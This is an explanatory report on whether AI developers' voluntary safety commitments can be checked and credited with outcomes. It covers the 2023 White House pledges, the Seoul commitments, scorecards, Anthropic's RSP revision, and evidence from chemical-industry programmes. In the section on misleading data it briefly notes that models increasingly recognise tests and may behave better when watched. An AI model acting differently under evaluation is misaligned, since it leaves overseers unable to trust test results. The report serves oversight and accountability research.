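# Verifying Whether AI Developers' Safety Commitments Change Outcomes When the Developers Control the Data

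## What developers promise and which data they hold

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many such promises about how they will test their models and when they would hold one back. Outsiders have difficulty checking whether these promises work because the company that made the promise also holds most of the records they would need.

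In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would red-team their major new models, which means having testers attack a model to find its flaws. A useful record for judging whether this made anyone safer would list the flaws the testers found, when engineers fixed each one, the result of a retest, and whether users later got the same dangerous answer from the model anyway. Each company keeps that record for its own models, if it keeps one at all, and the public gets a report that the company writes.

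### The promises

Red-teaming was the first of eight White House commitments. According to the text OpenAI published, the companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on each significant new release. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the best ones available at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

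The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. These promises are also voluntary, but they go further. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that states which risks it watches for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The signatories agreed to be transparent except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They named nobody outside the company to decide when those exceptions apply, but said they should still share the details with trusted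 parties such as their home governments.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have since published frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework defines levels of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has reached one, and specifies what happens if it has. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, prototyped the approach that many of these frameworks build on. It has since assessed several of the same companies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it significant free use of their models.

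The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the European Union and California now attach some legal duties to them. Developers still write the text and may revise it. Zhu compared successive versions and found that the developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count. A language model helped with the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. Vague wording is another obstacle to verification, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is often difficult to determine whether a developer has kept a commitment.

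The newest set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that it fits on a single page. The companies promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They later agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on December 3 that each company is to hire its external auditor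 by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Finding out whether the auditor's work made a model safer is much harder.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that the commitments of 2023 and 2024 relied on self-reporting, with no external verification. This is slightly too harsh, because outsiders have tested some models before release, though with the developer's permission.

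### From testing hours to harm avoided

People who evaluate public programmes often use a results chain, in which inputs support activities, activities produce outputs, and outputs are meant to lead to an outcome. In safety work, an output is something countable, such as a completed test or a published report, and an outcome is the change in actual harm or risk that the work is meant to achieve.

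For red-teaming, the input is the testers' hours and the activity is the attacking. The outputs are flaws found and flaws fixed. The outcome is harm avoided. Say that a developer pays for 2,000 hours, that its testers find 300 flaws, and that its engineers fix 240 of them (these are invented figures). It would be natural to report this as a success, and it may be one. But look at the 300. The number of flaws found is the number present, N, multiplied by the share that the testers catch, d:

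flaws found = N × d

If the model has 1,000 flaws and the testers catch 30%, they find 300. Suppose that next year they find 150. The new model may have only 500 flaws, or it may still have 1,000 and the testers, in a hurry, caught 15%. An outsider who has only the published count cannot tell which happened, because that requires an independent estimate of d, the share of flaws the testers catch. One way to estimate d is to plant known flaws and see how many the testers find.

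The number of flaws fixed is a little closer to what matters, but fixing 240 out of 300 could still leave the one that helps somebody make a weapon. Harm avoided is the hardest to measure because it is the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened without the safety work, and no log contains the harm that would have happened.

This gap was already visible a year after the White House commitments, when MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies about their progress for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024). Every company except Inflection, which declined to comment, said it conducted red-teaming. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also said they had worked with Thorn, a nonprofit, on risks to children. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, wanted to know how these measures reduced the risks. He also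 thought it unclear whether the companies would have taken them without the commitments.

Bommasani's two complaints are distinct from each other, and both are distinct from the complaint that a company broke its word. So there are three questions to ask of any safety commitment:

- Did the developer keep the promise? This is compliance: doing what the commitment says, whether or not safety improves.
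- Did safety improve? This concerns the outcome.
- Did the promise cause the improvement? This is attribution, and it requires showing that the change would not have happened without the commitment.

Keeping a safety promise, improving safety, and improving it because of the promise are three different things. A developer can keep a promise to test without making anyone safer if it red-teams every model and files the findings but fixes nothing. Safety can also improve while a promise lapses, for example because a large customer insisted on better safeguards. And a developer can keep its promise and improve safety for unrelated reasons. The White House commitments give some reason to suspect this last pattern. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, as one would expect a business to treat its most valuable asset anyway. They also promised to reward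 people who report flaws, but could do so by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes.

### The records, and why developers keep them private

Developer-held data are records that only the developer has, or that outsiders see only with its consent. Five kinds matter most for the three questions.

Internal test results are the most familiar data that developers hold. Outsiders normally see them in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how the developer reached the results can be scant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot usually tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. There are decent reasons to withhold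 some of this information. A full set of questions and answers on biological weapons would be hazardous to publish, and a test loses much of its value once future models have trained on it.

Logs of internal use show what a developer's own staff do with its models, and what the models do when working alone. Developers share this information with outsiders only in occasional remarks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to debug Codex's own training. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to disclose how long models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The argument for secrecy is that such details could expose a company's methods to competitors and help an attacker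 or a misbehaving model evade safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also list public relations among the developers' concerns, though this doesn't justify secrecy.

Incident records cover security breaches, misuse by customers and cases where a model did something nobody asked for. The public learns of an incident when the developer announces it or an outsider notices the damage, so it rarely hears about near misses. Raw records may contain customers' private conversations or describe unfixed weaknesses, which developers have good reason not to publish.

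Training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Outsiders mostly have to estimate it, and they know even less about how a developer divides its computing between products and internal research. Charnock and colleagues argue that a shift towards internal use can signal how fast AI research is becoming automated. The main worry about disclosing these figures is commercial, since they could reveal a large training run well before release. Disclosure could also harm safety, because competitors who see a shift towards internal use may hurry to match it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting normalised figures, which would show the trend without revealing the amounts.

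Staff surveys, unlike the other four, record what people believe or experience. A company might ask its engineers whether they could delay a release over a safety concern, or how much faster they work with a new model. Outsiders usually see no results, or only one number. Anthropic, for instance, reported a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. To weigh a number like that, readers need to know how the question was worded and roughly who did not answer. But employees speak more freely when they are anonymous, and a full table of answers from a team of six would identify people.

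Most of these are reasons not to publish the records, but they are much weaker reasons not to show them to an inspector bound to confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors and potential buyers. AI developers can also give such access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and to non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

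### Four ways the data can mislead

The most straightforward way for a company to mislead is to falsify its figures, for example by reporting 240 fixed flaws when its engineers fixed 100. Catching this requires checking original records that the company could not have altered to match its report. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Only the highest would rule out material deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible, so a careful outsider can currently make lying harder but cannot rule it out.

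A company can leave out unfavorable facts without saying anything false. The 240 repairs are real, but the company omits the severe flaw that it could not repair. Outside assessments can have similar omissions. METR let the four companies redact non-public information about themselves, and let any of them withdraw without disclosure before approving any of that information for publication. It noted a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its key claims were removed without a note. METR stands by its conclusions and was candid about the terms, but readers of the report cannot tell how much is missing.

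A company can distort its results by choosing a favourable definition of what to count, even if every number is true and nothing is missing. It might call a flaw fixed once the exact wording that triggered it stops working, though a paraphrase still succeeds. It can also choose which models to count. Many researchers define an internally deployed model as one available only within the company. Charnock and colleagues reject this definition because it excludes models that do sensitive work inside the company and are also sold outside it. A developer that used the narrower definition to report on "internal models" could omit the system that writes most of its code. This kind of distortion is the easiest for outsiders to detect, provided that the developer publishes its counting rules.

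Developers probably often make honest mistakes when testing their models, given the state of the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. A developer that publishes a reassuring result may therefore be sincerely mistaken. Access to the company's files would not expose the mistake, because the files contain the same wrong result. Exposing it requires a different test, preferably not a close copy, since a model that recognises the original may well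 recognise the copy too.

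## Checking whether a promise was kept

Compliance should be the easiest of the three questions to answer, because nobody has to measure harm or work out what would have happened without the promise. A developer complies with a commitment if it does what the text in force at the time requires, by the date the text sets. Outsiders still struggle to check this because the developer holds the records and many commitments leave open what would count as keeping them.

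### What makes a promise checkable

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know five things:

- the actor, meaning who has to do it (a named officer is better than "the company", since someone can then ask that officer)
- the act, described so that two strangers would agree on whether it happened
- the deadline
- the threshold, meaning the condition that triggers the act, or the amount of it that is enough
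- the record of what happened, and who outside the company may see it

The White House commitments of 2023 mostly state who will act and what they will do. The companies promised to red-team their major new models, for instance, but the text sets no minimum amount of testing. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which cites the Washington Post, OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through its internal tests in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. It is still hard to call this a broken promise, because one week of testing can count as red-teaming.

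Other promises are even vaguer, such as the companies' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To score this promise in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to supply their own standard. A company passed if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. A company that failed could fairly reply that it had never agreed to this standard.

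Here is one way to rewrite the promise so that an auditor could check it (the numbers are only examples):

> Before releasing any new flagship model, the company will give its head of trust and safety at least 20 working days to test it. If more than 1% of the test prompts about child safety produce a prohibited answer, the head will refuse approval in writing, and the company will not release the model until a retest shows a figure of 1% or less. Within five days of each release, the company will send the test results and the signed approval to its external auditor.

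An auditor with these files and a list of release dates could check compliance in an afternoon. The rewrite is narrower than the original, since empowering a team presumably means more than giving it a veto over one kind of failure. A company could comply fully with the new version while halving the team's budget. Whoever chooses the test prompts could also make the 1% meaningless by choosing easy ones. But people can see these faults in the text and argue about them before anyone signs. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough, and they suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each one.

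### Scoring sixteen companies on what they publish

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined, using only what each company had itself published up to December 31, 2024, and not press reports or leaks. A company got 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

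The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better, in which case the promises may have changed little.

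Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give this average as 22.9%. They list Palantir among the 11 zeros but give it full marks in their detailed results. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it received full marks.

Either figure looks alarming, but a zero is weak evidence that a company leaves its weights unprotected. A company got a point only if it kept the promise and also published enough to show it. Roughly:

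score = k × p

Here k is the share of promises that the companies kept, and p is the share of those kept promises for which they published evidence. If the companies kept 90% of their promises on weight security and published evidence for 20% of those, their average score would be 18%. It would also be 18% if they kept 20% of their promises and published evidence for 90% of those. Nobody can tell from the score which of these happened.

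Seven of the eight commitments did not oblige the companies to publish anything about how they met them, and a company has reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that every security indicator was met by at least one company through public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how well they protect their weights.

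Scores can also be too high. Companies averaged highest, at 92.2%, on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Those marks covered four indicators, or 13.3% of the total, which equals Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and another child-protection organisation, even though its end-to-end encryption makes it impossible to detect the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

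A better scorecard would mark each promise as kept, broken, not shown, or not applicable. Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score, so someone could reclassify the zeros this way. Most would probably be "not shown", since companies rarely publish proof that they broke a promise.

### What other scorecards measure

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) covers an accord that 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed in February 2024. The signatories made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections, and they had three chances to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and that September they could submit updates for publication on the accord's website. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, sent its own request in December, and twelve companies answered it.

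The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so its top rating is "commitment met per self-report". For its overall ratings, it used each company's best result from the three rounds. These terms are generous, but many companies still left gaps. Across the three rounds, the companies that responded addressed an average of only 66.4% of the commitments. Some of the answers said little. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, but described no specific mechanism for stopping them. The review therefore measures how fully companies answer when asked. Its reviewers handled irrelevant commitments better than Wang and colleagues did, by marking them as not applicable. For example, they did not expect ARM, which designs processors, to have a policy on election content. But their lowest rating covers both companies that reported nothing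 and companies that made no progress, so it again fails to separate breaking a promise from not reporting on it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores disclosure and isn't intended to measure compliance. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. For example, a company can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if they are far too high. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, which led the White House ranking, was in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM scored only 53% in that ranking, with a zero for weight security. Both studies count public disclosures, so their results differ mostly because they count different ones. A third of the transparency indicators cover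 the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing, and the companies had promised the White House almost nothing about those.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but part of the fall may come from changes to the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators that year, made several others harder to meet, and scored some companies for the first time. Some companies' disclosure did get worse, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. A reader would have to compare the two editions indicator by indicator to find out how much of the fall is real.

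For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators across six areas. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies returned. Each expert could weight the indicators freely, so the grades measure informed opinion. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

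Some of the indicators rest on outsiders' tests of the models, which are closer to outcomes than anything Wang and colleagues scored. Others have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. For example, the grade for information sharing depends partly on whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful and that it finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they so rarely disclose it.

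Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Anyone can download Mistral's weights, so the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and can build in the controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a provider stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that gives its weights away can hardly do so. But openness does not explain the whole grade. Alibaba also releases open weights, and it got a C- for current harms while Mistral got an F. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. Releasing open weights does not prevent a company from publishing one, but the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral has no such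 framework.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. The institute publishes all the evidence the graders saw, so readers can judge it themselves instead of relying on the grades.

### Promises rewritten before they bind

A checker can score a promise only if its terms stay the same, but developers can rewrite their safety frameworks. The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment.

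The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on them. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

In a post on its website explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said the main difficulty was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments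 had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it came to think that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice was good for outsiders, because if the conditions of the pause commitment had been trivial to meet, every scorecard would have shown it as kept.

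The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defends the change. The author argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The author also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A reader of the post wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and in most of these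 conversations had invited them to hold Anthropic to it.

The defence is right that revising a policy doesn't break it if its text allows revision. Anthropic also says that it made the change before its models reached the higher levels, so the duty to pause had apparently never applied. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that its maker can cancel at any time before it takes effect, and Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged them to rely on this one. Nor did Anthropic describe the change as a technicality. It told Business Insider, as quoted by Firstpost, that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause. The most accurate mark for this promise is "withdrawn", which a scorecard needs to include alongside "kept" and "broken".

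The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, as Anthropic had. One of its reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

Anyone who wants to check compliance over time therefore has to keep dated copies of each commitment and judge each action against the text in force that day. Suppose a developer replaces a policy like Anthropic's old one with a policy like the new one in February. It trains one model in January and another in March, both without the safeguards the old policy required. Only the January model broke the policy in force at the time, but a checker who reads only the current version will find nothing wrong with either. The developer's own summary of its changes can't replace the old text, because Zhu found that such summaries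 miss many of the material changes. The old text may also be hard to find later, since Wang and colleagues observe that companies often remove documents from their websites. The copies should be stored where the developer cannot alter them.

The White House commitments exist in two versions. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the best in the industry, while the September 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Inflection signed in July and Cohere in September. If both had then released equally powerful models that beat their own previous best but not GPT-4, the commitments would have required only Cohere to red-team its model.

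A company scored against the text in force can raise its score by deleting its hardest promises. So the checker should list every withdrawn promise beside the score, with the date and the reason the company gave.

### When compliance and safety come apart

A company can keep a promise without making anyone safer. For example, the White House signatories promised bug bounties. According to Transformer, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment in 2024 but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who found a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon could therefore expect no reward for reporting it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so vaguely that such a programme arguably complied. Wang and colleagues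 gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their programmes. The programmes may have made the companies' software more secure, but they probably did little about unsafe behaviour by models, which the commitment mentions by name. The checker should still mark the promise as kept, and note beside the mark what the programme left out.

A broken promise is harder to assess when it seems to have done no harm. Suppose the critics are right that Anthropic broke its promise to pause. GovAI points out that Anthropic is not lowering its existing safeguards, so its models were presumably no more dangerous the day after the change than the day before. But a promise to pause matters only when a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards, so dropping the promise has no measurable effect until then. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also thinks the retreat has undermined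 every developer's safety framework, since a company can now point to Anthropic when it weakens its own. A careful checker would record which safeguards Anthropic had in place in February 2026, and check again when one of its models reaches a level at which the old policy would have required more.

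## Did the promise cause the result?

A 2024 MIT Technology Review article on the White House commitments opened by crediting them with better red-teaming, but Rishi Bommasani said in the same article that he was unsure whether they had changed anything. The companies' replies fit both views because they describe only what the companies did after signing, and the disagreement is about what they would have done without signing.

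Social scientists call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. Attribution means comparing it with what actually happened:

effect of the promise = outcome with the promise − outcome without it

A company either signed in July 2023 or did not, so researchers can observe only the outcome of the choice it made. To judge whether signing caused a result, they have to estimate what would have happened under the other choice, using evidence such as the company's own past, the record of companies that did not sign, or documents that show how the company reached a decision.

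### Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not

Suppose that three companies sign a safety commitment and three similar companies do not. These invented figures give the average number of serious incidents per company, in the year before the signing and the year after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Other companies | 9 | 7 | −2 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the signatories' own past is the counterfactual, and the estimated effect of the promise is a fall of 3 incidents. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed, which is unlikely in an industry that keeps replacing its main products. Incidents also fell at the companies that promised nothing, perhaps because a supplier fixed a flaw in software that all six companies used. Comparing the two groups only after the signing gives a gap of 2, but the signatories already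 had fewer incidents before they signed.

A difference-in-differences estimate deals with both problems by subtracting the other companies' change from the signatories' change:

(5 − 8) − (7 − 9) = −3 − (−2) = −1

The estimated effect of the promise is a fall of 1, not 3. This estimate is correct only if the signatories' incidents would also have fallen by 2 without the promise, which statisticians call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can prove the assumption, but a researcher with several years of earlier data can check whether incidents in the two groups followed similar trends before the signing.

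The assumption is doubtful because companies choose whether to sign. A company that has already hired more testers loses nothing by promising to test. If the signatories' incidents would have fallen by 3 anyway, the promise had no effect and the estimate is too high. Wang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the early White House signatories. But a company may also sign because it expects trouble and wants political cover. If the signatories' incidents would have stayed at 8 without the promise, it prevented 3 of them and the estimate is too low.

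Promises can also affect companies that never made them. Suppose that incidents would have fallen by 1 at every company without the promise, and that the promise prevented another 2 at each signatory. Suppose also that the other companies copied some of the signatories' tests, which prevented 1 more incident at each of them. Incidents then fall by 3 at each signatory and by 2 at each other company, which matches the table. The estimate is the difference, 1, although the promise prevented 2 incidents per signatory. Such spillovers are likely in AI because competitors can read each other's published safety frameworks.

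With so few companies, luck matters a lot. If incidents happen independently of one another, a company that had 8 this year could easily have had 5 or 11. With three companies in each group, the standard error of the estimate is √((8 + 5 + 9 + 7) / 3), or about 3.1 incidents, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 5. For an effect of one incident to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 116 companies in each group, all recording their incidents equally well. Far fewer companies than that build frontier models, and most of the leading ones have signed some kind of commitment.

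Because non-signatories are scarce, a staggered design compares early signatories with companies that signed later. Companies joined the White House commitments in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, so someone could compare Google with Apple during the year when Google had signed and Apple had not. But Apple is a poor comparison for Google, which scored far higher on Wang and colleagues' scorecard. The September 2023 companies signed only two months after the first group, which is too short a gap for most safety work to show results. A company that knows it will sign soon may also start changing before it signs.

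### Responsible Care

Researchers have used these methods on older promises, including those of the US chemical industry. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The programme set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check.

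Evaluators could still measure pollution, because larger factories have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and allowed for each facility's size and line of business.

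The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look highly successful. But King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The difference-in-differences estimate of the programme's effect on the yearly rate of improvement is therefore about −9 percentage points.

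King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members counts a benefit of Responsible Care against it. Or non-members may have improved for unrelated reasons, such as the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison depends only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them, since membership grew from 130 to 160 firms.

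*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to address self-selection. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow's plants pass cleaner technology on to each other, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for signs of this.

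The study estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no effect in most tests and a rise of 7% to 9% in others.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66. So the programme may have increased pollution while reducing accidents, though the size of the reduction depends heavily on the method. One possible explanation for the difference is that accidents threatened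 the whole industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

King and Lenox thought such a programme might need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge the companies. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 to compare participating facilities with others before and after the change. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification may have done nothing, or accidents may have been too rare for the study to detect a modest improvement.

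### The 33/50 Program

The EPA's 33/50 Program resembles the White House commitments more closely because the government asked for the promises and did not punish companies that refused or dropped out. In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to help reduce national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% target in 1994.

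However, the EPA measured the reductions from 1988, three years before the programme started. Any reduction between 1988 and 1990 therefore counted towards the goal, whatever its cause, according to a National Academies volume. The US Congress's auditing office concluded that most of the reductions could not readily be attributed to the programme, because substantial reductions came before it began or from companies that had not joined (GAO, 1994). AI companies could likewise count earlier reductions by pledging in 2026 to halve their incidents from the 2023 level.

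Later researchers who tried to isolate the effect disagreed. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report that Khanna and Damon (1999) found significant reductions, but that Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued the effect disappears after adjusting for changes over time. A similar adjustment reduced the effect from 3 to 1 in the invented example above.

The apparent effect of joining a voluntary program also depends on which companies are compared. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) gives raw figures for 1991 to 1995. In the EPA's full data, participating firms cut their releases by 41.8% and the others by 30.4%. Among the publicly owned firms in the paper's sample, participants cut releases by 42.4% and the others by 43.6%, so the apparent benefit of joining disappears even without statistical adjustment.

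Vidovic and Khanna then compared 126 facilities that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not, all owned by parent companies that had joined, and found no significant effect. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on facilities but found that participants reduced releases significantly faster. Bi and Khanna's comparison group seems to explain part of the disagreement. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of that study included facilities whose parent companies had never joined. Those facilities may differ from participants in many ways. But Vidovic and Khanna's narrower comparison could miss an effect of the promise, because a parent company that took its promise seriously could have cut pollution at both groups of facilities.

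Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary programmes quite effective while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or harmful. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that evaluators have tended to overstate the benefits because of poor data and self-selection.

### What carries over to AI

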